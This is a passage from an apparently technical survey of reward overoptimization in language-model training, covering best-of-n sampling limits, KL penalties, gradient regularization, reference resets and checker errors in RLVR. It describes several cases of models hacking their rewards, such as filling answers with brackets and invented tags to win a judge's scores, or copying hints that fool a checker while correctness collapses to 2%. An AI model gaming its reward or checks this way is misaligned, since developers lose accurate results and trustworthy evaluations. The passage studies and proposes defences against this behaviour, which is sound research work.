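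In practice, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1), 1,000 comparisons can support at most about 7.6 nats of useful optimization, and a million can support about 14.5. This thousandfold increase in data nearly doubles the useful budget but raises the maximum gain by only 38%. Doubling the data adds at most 0.69 nats. A designer can't use this rule to set the first budget, because *p* is an idealization that nobody can readily measure for a real model.

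Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed base policy and applied best-of-*n* to them. They also reweighted the same answers with the exponential formula for a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

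The height of the gold peak closely followed the predicted √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy with best-of-*n*, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%.

These results establish that returns to data diminish sharply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact law. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better than √(ln *M*) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. In the tests, √(ln *M*) had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the amount of data increased, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied ones. The fits also describe only the height of the peak, and don't test whether the KL divergence at which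 it occurs grows with ln *M*, as the budget rule requires.

### Does quality fall past the budget, or only level off?

In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, gold reward levels off. The model's proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so a policy that raises its expected proxy reward raises its expected gold reward by the same amount. A trained reward model has further errors that optimization can exploit, and gold reward clearly fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues plot gold reward against *n* for four amounts of data but don't analyse what happens after the peak.

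The levelling off also depends on their model's assumption that unfamiliar answers are as good on average as the base policy's. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar model with nearly the opposite assumption, that most of the outcomes a very capable agent could bring about are far worse than the status quo. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world disastrously. In this second model, strongly optimizing a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward ends in catastrophe, while limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A KL budget set somewhat too high would therefore waste effort in the first model but could be disastrous in the second.

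## Can best-of-n sampling be limited so that more samples do no harm?

Best-of-*n* is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use with language models. Like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, it can make an answer at most *n* times as likely, so the limit loosens as *n* grows, and true reward can then fall. Several recent methods prevented most of the fall in experiments, but the most cautious of them also gave up some of the benefit of extra samples when the proxy was good. All of them have a setting that is hard to choose well without measuring the true reward.

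### How best-of-n differs from a quantilizer

Suppose a designer sorts the base policy's answers by proxy reward and gives each a rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true reward of answers at rank *u*. The average true reward of best-of-*n*, in the standard formula that *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses, is then

∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

The multiplier described earlier, *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹, decreases gradually below the top ranks, so about 37% of best-of-100's choices come from below the cut-off of a quantilizer with *q* = 1/100.

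Those lower-ranked choices reduce reward somewhat under light optimization but protect against exploits under heavy optimization. In a toy example from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true reward is proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), where *u* is the proxy percentile written as a fraction. True reward is therefore highest at about the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. The scale runs from 0 to 1. The quantilizer results below use the same formula with the quantilizer's multiplier instead.

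| *n* | Best-of-*n* | Quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Best-of-*n* peaks at *n* = 12 or 13 and has lost almost three quarters of its gain by *n* = 80. The quantilizer has lost all of its gain by that point because it picks only from the top 1.25% of answers, where the proxy is most misleading.

### Why a well-chosen n works and a large one fails

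*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off using coverage, which measures how readily the base policy produces the answers that a better policy would give. For each answer, the paper divides its probability under the better policy by its probability under the base policy. Uniform coverage is the largest of these ratios, and average coverage is the ratio averaged over answers drawn from the better policy. Lower values are better for both.

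If the base policy is right 2% of the time and the better policy gives only those right answers, in the same proportions, uniform coverage and average coverage are both 50. They differ when the better policy sometimes gives answers that the base policy almost never does. Suppose 99% of the better policy's answers are twice as likely as under the base policy and the other 1% are 1,000 times as likely. Uniform coverage is then 1,000, but average coverage is only about 12.

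If uniform coverage is *C* and *n* is at least *C*, best-of-*n* falls short of the better policy by at most a constant multiple of

*R* exp(−*n*/*C*) + ε√*n*,

where *R* is the maximum reward and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. The first term reflects the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and it shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The second reflects the proxy's errors. Because of its *n*-fold cap, best-of-*n* can multiply the mean squared error by at most *n*, and the root-mean-square error by at most √*n*.

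Setting *n* to *C* ln(*R*/ε) balances the two risks. With *C* = 50, *R* = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 230 draws and an error term of about 0.15. At 8,192 draws the error term is about 0.91, which is most of the reward range. The error term is a worst-case limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly with √*n*. They prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller loss than best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*, as long as uniform coverage is not much worse than average coverage.

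Uniform coverage is often far worse than average coverage, however, and best-of-*n* is then no longer optimal. If only average coverage is good, its guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) even at the best *n*, while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the proxy's error 1,000 times smaller would therefore reduce the guaranteed loss 1,000-fold for the best method but only 100-fold for best-of-*n*. This gap arises because increasing *n* makes the draws more likely to include a good answer but also loosens the limit on exploits.

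### Separating the search from the limit

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives these jobs to two separate settings. The number of draws *N* controls how widely it searches, and a coefficient β controls how strongly it favours high proxy rewards. It works as follows:

1. Draw *N* answers from the base policy and score each with the proxy.
2. Give each answer a weight of (*r* − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, where *r* is its proxy reward. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1.
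3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (*R* − λ)/β. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale up to 1, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The largest possible weight is 5, so the method accepts the third answer with probability 20% and the fourth with probability 60%.

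An answer's weight is roughly its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Choosing answers this way approximates the best policy under a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making rare answers common much more heavily than KL does. The weights rise linearly with the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty they rise exponentially. In the earlier example with rare exploits, the chi-squared policy with β = 0.15 picks exploits about 1% of the time and has an average true reward of about 0.71, compared with about 0.54 for the best KL penalty.

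The straight line also reduces the number of draws needed, which grows roughly with *R*/β, compared with exp(*R*/β) for sampling a KL-penalized policy in the same way. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, *R*/β is 10 and exp(*R*/β) is about 22,000.

*N* no longer sets the limit, so drawing more answers does not loosen it. For any β, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on true reward that holds for every sufficiently large *N*. True reward can still decline if it starts above this bound, but it cannot fall below it. The best β depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, which a designer may not know.

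### What the chi-squared limit saved and cost

Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems, and college-level maths and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly sampled from these. The true reward measured whether the final answer was correct.

On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of four reward models, the accuracy of best-of-*n* first rose and then fell as *n* grew. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and then levelled off. The table shows the relative change in each method's accuracy from the base policy (*n* = 1) to 8,192 samples, so +10% would mean a rise from 50% to 55%. ARMO-RM is the largest of the four reward models.

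| Base policy | OASST, best-of-*n* | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-*n* | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, InferenceTimePessimism turned every loss into a gain, though two of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. With the strong one, best-of-*n* did no harm, and InferenceTimePessimism only reduced the gains, most clearly for Mistral-7B, which lost about a sixth of its gain. Huang and colleagues examined one question closely and found that ARMO-RM scored the best correct answers above every wrong one. In that situation, picking the top-scoring answer is the right policy, and a limit can only make the results worse.

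The comparison also gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but fixed *n* at 8,192. They report that best-of-*n* performs about as well when *n* is well chosen. The practical benefit of InferenceTimePessimism is therefore that extra samples do little harm, not that its best performance is higher. Their theory predicts similar best performance on questions with right and wrong answers, where the two kinds of coverage are equal. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs.

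The choice of measure matters too. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse win rate (how often one method's answer beats another's) instead of average true reward. Best-of-*n* can still suffer from reward hacking by this measure, but they prove that a simple variant avoids it and performs optimally, while earlier approaches are suboptimal. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on the distribution of proxy scores as well as the proxy's accuracy, and proposes a method between best-of-*n* and more pessimistic methods.

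### Finding the peak with true-reward scores

A designer can also keep best-of-*n* and try to stop adding samples when results are best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a program for doing this with best-of-*n* and two variants.

One variant, soft best-of-*n*, draws *n* answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ*r*). Here λ sets how strongly the method favors high-reward answers and is not the cut-off above. At λ = 0 the method picks at random, which is the same as using the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. The designer can therefore draw many answers without always taking the top one.

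The other variant, Best-of-Poisson, samples one answer plus a random number of extra answers, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy rewards are first converted to ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that can achieve the same average rank. It can therefore imitate policies trained with different KL penalties with little compute. Using ranks also means that no answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely, however high its raw score.

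The paper calls the rise and fall of true reward "inevitable" for a class of methods that includes best-of-*n* and Best-of-Poisson, but its theorem also allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. For a smooth true reward, the rise and fall occurs when true reward increases with the proxy among the lowest-ranked answers and decreases among the highest-ranked ones.

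Even this version is too strong, because it implies that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward of best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as *n* grows. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward then peaks at about 0.61 when *n* is 3, falls to about 0.05 when *n* is 50, and peaks again at about 0.70 when *n* is roughly 2,600. A designer who stopped increasing *n* at the first decline would miss the higher peak.

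HedgeTune looks for a point where the true-reward curve is flat. When *n* increases slightly, answers ranked above exp(−1/*n*), which is the 92nd percentile at *n* = 12, become more likely, and those below it become less likely. At the peak, the true reward gained from the higher-ranked answers equals the loss from the lower-ranked ones. In the toy example, HedgeTune found the peak exactly, so it would keep the true reward of 0.68 at 12 draws instead of letting it fall to 0.32 at 80.

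HedgeTune needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers, but not access to the language model itself. The researchers suggest getting the true scores from a stronger model or an expensive reward model, as a one-time calibration. The resulting setting can only be as good as those scores. It is also an average over the calibration questions, and Huang and colleagues point out that the turning point can differ between prompts.

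The researchers tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, after reversing the relation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring summaries. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-*n* with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* once about 50 samples were drawn.

They also used trained proxies and a gold reward model, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell under best-of-*n*, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and stayed almost level as *n* grew. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes no use of the proxy. In a few runs gold reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large *n*, so an early decline isn't always a reason to stop increasing *n*.

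### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, which they call caution, adjusts the score of each answer separately:

adjusted score = proxy reward − λ × prediction error.

The prediction error comes from a small network that learns to reproduce internal features from the reward model's first ten layers. Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers that the base policy wrote to GSM8K training questions, without labelling which were correct. The network predicts the features well for answers like those and badly for unfamiliar ones. The method then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

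Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy, with OASST again as the reward model. They tested on new GSM8K questions, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *n* and at the largest *n*, 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, *n* = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, *n* = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, *n* = 512 |
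|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Proxy reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and cut the later decline from 7.7 points to 1.5. This is better than InferenceTimePessimism, which mostly matched a well-tuned best-of-*n*. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement over the final accuracy of best-of-*n*, but that figure compares caution's peak with best-of-*n* at 512 samples. With both at 512, the relative improvement is about 13%.

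Outside GSM8K, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the proxy reward model. On BigBench-Hard, adding the proxy cut accuracy at 512 draws from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the proxy failing badly on unfamiliar tasks, so that the best strategy is to ignore it and pick the most typical-looking answer. The full method, which uses both, still lost 7.5 points from its peak on BigBench-Hard, so the penalty only partly offsets a bad proxy.

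Some of the improvement on GSM8K probably comes from formatting. The questions require the final answer in a particular form, but the reward model favoured long, step-by-step answers that didn't use it. In one example, it gave a very high score to an answer about laundry that was both wrong and incorrectly formatted. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues note that many GSM8K answers contain the right number but not in the required form, and that the penalty filters these out. This is useful, but easier than recognizing faulty reasoning.

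The method tolerated a range of penalty strengths. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on a common scale and weighted them using λ, where λ = 1 means the penalty alone. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 draws was 72.5% with λ = 0.2, 80.2% with λ = 0.6 and 81.0% with λ = 0.8. The choice of features mattered more. When the network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%. Making the network better at predicting the reward model's features didn't help either, apparently because it then also predicted them well for unusual answers.

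Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-*n* in a simplified model where the proxy equals the true reward plus an error from irrelevant features. In that model, best-of-*n* keeps improving as *n* grows but loses a fixed share of the possible gain, about 29% if the true reward and the error vary equally. With caution, the share lost shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The proof shows that caution can filter out noise, but it doesn't cover the case where more samples lower the true reward. The evidence on that case comes from the experiments, which used one base policy and tested the penalty mainly with one weak reward model.

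## Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Unlike best-of-*n*, reinforcement learning changes the base policy, and the usual way to limit the change is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more for gold reward than stopping training earlier would have. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it can do more, especially when the proxy is a language-model judge, but that other changes to training often work better. When the proxy is a pass-or-fail check, the penalty can even preserve hacks that training would otherwise have removed.

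### The result that made the penalty look redundant

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. With a penalty, the gold reward settled earlier in training. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same for every penalty strength.

In the earlier example of their reinforcement-learning curve, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats. If the result holds, a penalty that keeps the policy at 4 nats gives a gain of 1.31, and so does stopping an unpenalized run as it passes 4 nats. The penalty's only advantage is that the policy stays at 4 nats, so the designer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment.

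The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is plausibly because it discourages changes that add divergence without adding proxy reward, leaving more room for changes that raise the reward. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was always wider with a penalty. A designer who could see only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of the experiments described earlier because it widened the gap.

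Gao and colleagues also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that the designer chooses before training. Their training algorithm, PPO, discourages the new policy from differing much from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift away from the base policy. Even their runs without a KL penalty were therefore somewhat restrained. They observed that PPO's indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

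### Early stopping with and without a penalty

If a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping, it should add nothing to a run that already stops early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the proxy reward models. It later served as the true reward by judging the trained policies' answers against reference answers.

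The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO, which draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. They compared four conditions:

- No penalty.
- An ordinary KL penalty, which measures divergence from the base policy throughout.
- Reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the policy it measures from with the current one.
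- Gradient regularization, which drops the KL penalty and steers training away from policies whose proxy reward changes sharply when the network changes slightly.

The table shows win rates against the reference answers. The figures for 1.5 billion parameters cover three repetitions of the whole process, each with a new base policy and reward model.

| Method, with early stopping | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
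|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because Ackermann and colleagues reported the best of five penalty strengths for the two smaller models and the best of two for the largest. Even so, the penalty did better at every model size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only stops training early.

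The choice of algorithm may explain why Gao and colleagues found otherwise. Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch of answers, which reduces their version of GRPO to a basic method without a built-in limit like PPO's. An explicit penalty may matter more when nothing else slows changes to the policy, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Moving the reference point

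Reference resets provide a second reason to doubt that KL divergence alone determines gold reward. Suppose training reaches the best policy under the penalty before each reset. By the formula derived earlier, the first period ends at a policy proportional to π₀ exp(*r*/β). The second period starts from that policy and multiplies by the same factor again, giving π₀ exp(2*r*/β). After *i* periods, the result is

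π₀(*a*) exp(*i* × *r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

which is the best policy under a single, fixed penalty with coefficient β/*i*. Five periods at β = 0.3 should therefore end in the same place as one long run at β = 0.06. If only the destination mattered, resets would be a roundabout way to weaken the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on a standard task, summarizing Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

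| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets scored 8 to 16 points higher for three of the four models and made no difference for the fourth. For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty strength did as well as resets. A schedule that divided β by *i* in each period without resetting the reference did better than a fixed penalty, but not as well as resets.

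The route to a policy therefore matters as well as the distance. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because each period gives training time to settle. After a reset, the proxy reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the policy drifts to a flatter region, where small changes to the network affect the proxy reward less. In the Pythia 1B run, the reward model's errors on the policy's answers fell at the same time, so the next period began with a more accurate proxy. This approach takes many more training steps.

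This resembles PPO's built-in limit, which also measures change from a recent policy instead of the original one. But PPO's reference policy is far more recent, so the resemblance is at most a hint about Gao and colleagues' puzzle.

### Why flat regions might be safer

Gradient regularization aims for flat regions directly. It maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²,

where the gradient measures how steeply the expected proxy reward changes as the network's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it:

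1. Compute the gradient for a batch of answers.
2. Take a tiny trial step in that direction and compute the gradient again for the same answers.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.
4. Undo the trial step, then apply an update that combines the ordinary gradient with a correction toward gentler slopes.

The second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was negligible.

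The argument for doing this assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.1 in true reward but by more than 2 in proxy reward. In the standard model of preferences, people would choose either answer at most 52.5% of the time, but the proxy predicts at least 88% for the one it scores higher, so it must be wrong about this pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the proxy's prediction error must be, and that flatter maxima limit how often the policy can produce them.

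The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, but words are discrete. It also covers only errors that make the proxy too steep, and a proxy can be wrong where it is flat. If a reward model prefers longer answers over a wide range of lengths, for example, gradient regularization would not obviously stop the policy from writing longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make reward hacking worse in such cases, though they did not observe this.

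The accuracy of the reward model affected which method did best. In the three repetitions with 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularization clearly did best when the reward model was less accurate, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. This makes sense if gradient regularization mainly protects against errors in the reward model, since a more accurate model has fewer of them.

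### A penalty that was too weak to stop anything

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SignCert-PO. Because a KL penalty treats good and bad changes alike, the method adds a second safeguard that checks individual answers.

Under GRPO, an answer's advantage is its proxy reward minus the average for its group. Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A small error in the reward model does little harm unless it flips that sign. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip it:

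radius = |advantage| / ‖*h* − *h̄*‖,

where *h* is the list of internal features that the last layer turns into a score, and *h̄* is the group's average. The radius is small when an answer scores close to the average, or when its features are unusual for the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a threshold.

For example, suppose ε = 0.1. An answer with an advantage of 2 and a feature distance of 5 has a radius of 0.4, so its multiplier is 0.75 and it keeps 75% of its influence. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 10 has a radius of 0.05, so its multiplier is −1. Training makes this answer less likely, although the reward model scored it above average. In the experiments with Pythia 1B, the threshold reversed the sign for 40% of the answers in each batch.

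Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on Reddit summaries with three strengths of KL penalty. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than GRPO with the same penalty. At 0.01, its win rate was 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary GRPO and 15.7% for the base policy. So SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, but it worked with a weaker one.

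The gold reward of ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then declined, so the penalty did not even match the effect of early stopping. Stopping at the peak would have prevented the decline, but the peak was still below SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training.

The sweep stopped at a coefficient of 0.01, which probably makes the KL penalty look worse than it is. Ackermann and colleagues used the same model, task and gold reward model, searched β from 0.03 to 0.08, and reached 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. The two setups differ in other ways, and the coefficients may not be exactly comparable, but a stronger penalty alone might have closed most of the gap.

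SignCert-PO also did not help in every test. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, its win rate on summaries was 66.0%, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 66.9%. It helped the same model more clearly on AlpacaFarm, where the base policy's win rate was 37.8%, ordinary GRPO lowered it to 26.9%, and SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the proxy is an automatic check instead of a model of people's preferences. The check might compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program against tests. Ackermann and colleagues report that, among language models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the KL penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. The usual reason for dropping the penalty is to let the policy move further from the base policy, and the reason given for keeping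 it is stable training.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when the reward checks answers accurately. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K maths problems with two kinds of reward. One compared the final answer with the correct one. For the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct solution scored the answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also gave points for following the required format. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training, with figures for the smaller model averaged over three runs.

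| Source of the correctness reward | Policy size | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact comparison | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

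When the reward came from an exact comparison, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and made little difference to the larger model's. When the reward came from a judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty, and the smaller model hacked the judge by filling its answers with brackets and invented tags that earned high scores.

The exact comparison comes close to the true reward, so the gain in unpenalized runs that use it is roughly the most a model could have gained. By that measure, the larger model recovered about 51% of the possible gain with the KL penalty and 86% with gradient regularization. With neither, it lost about as much as it could have gained. The smaller model recovered 43% with the KL penalty, 77% with gradient regularization and 36% with neither, and the difference between 43% and 36% is within the noise.

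Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method for these runs, so the best KL penalty might do better. The scores also come from the end of training. In the smaller model's unpenalized run with the judge, accuracy peaked early, so stopping at the right time would have preserved some of it. The judge experiment shows that a KL penalty can prevent a collapse, but not that it beats early stopping.

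Gradient regularization also helped a little when the reward was rule-based. On the harder MATH problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, while training without regularization raised it to 54.8%. In the unregularized run, accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems kept rising after step 250, while accuracy on the rest fell by one or two points. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but the drops are small.

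### A pass-or-fail reward changes the theory

A pass-or-fail check gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers a reward of 0. A wrong answer that the check accepts counts as a hack here, and it gets the same reward as a correct one.

The best KL-penalized policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the base policy, so hacks (wrong answers that the reward accepts) stay as common relative to correct answers as they were at the start. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and gives a rejected answer the other 60%. The best KL-penalized policy will still give three correct answers for every accepted wrong one.

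| Policy | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Limit as β approaches zero | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Correct answers outnumber hacks three to one in every row. Weakening the penalty always raises the share of correct answers, so there is no peak to stop at. If the check accepts every correct answer, the best KL-penalized policy can't Goodhart in the sense of losing true reward as proxy reward rises. Its only hacks are those the base policy already produced, and the ratio of hacks to correct answers stays the same as in the base policy.

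Actual training doesn't follow this formula, particularly without a penalty. In a simplified case with one question and one adjustable number per answer, an ordinary gradient step favours whichever accepted answer is already more common. If hacks start out more common than correct answers, the gap widens until the policy stops giving rejected answers.

### Rising acceptance, collapsing correctness

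*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how bad the result can be. A language model is given six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits, so a full answer has twelve digits. The checker looks only at the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right but at least one of the first ten is wrong, so copying the hint passes the check but gives a wrong answer.

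They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, so the base policy could already hack. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each.

On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were hacks rose from 56% to 98%. All five runs showed the same pattern, and so did runs from a second base policy, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

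None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they are not evidence that the penalty fails. The theory gives a rough estimate of the best a penalty could have done. If it had kept the base policy's mix of accepted answers, about 44% of answers would have been correct at the same level of acceptance, rather than 2.2%, but more than half would still have been hacks.

Moya and colleagues also trained simpler policies from different starting points, again without a KL penalty. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout the experiment. At 30% it rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Stopping early would have helped at 30%, but at 50% it would have been better not to train at all.

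They also prove that no method can reliably do better using only the checker's information. Suppose the checker accepts two answers to a question, only one of which is correct. The training record is the same whichever answer is correct. A correction that makes the first answer less likely therefore removes hacks if that answer is wrong, but otherwise removes correct answers. This limit applies to both KL penalties and gradient regularization. In one of their tests with a small neural network, the probability of hacks rose despite gradient regularization.

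The proof concerns guarantees over every arrangement of right and wrong answers. A penalty can still help in practice if hacks tend to share a trait, such as being rare under the base policy or depending on fragile quirks of a judge. Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that hacks sometimes do.

Moya and colleagues' solution is to check whether some accepted answers are really correct and adjust each update to make the known hacks less likely. When they checked a quarter of accepted answers, or about 72 per run, correctness reached 95.2% instead of 2.2%. They did not compare this method with a KL penalty.

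### When the penalty preserves hacks

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, training without a penalty made the mix of accepted answers worse. Such training can also improve the mix, and a KL penalty then hinders that improvement. Li, Pandey and Chen found both effects in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), using a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

A network with about 100,000 parameters learns to multiply two digits between 2 and 9. The task has 64 questions, and each answer is one of 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the checker accepts the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. The base policy has an accuracy of 0.441.

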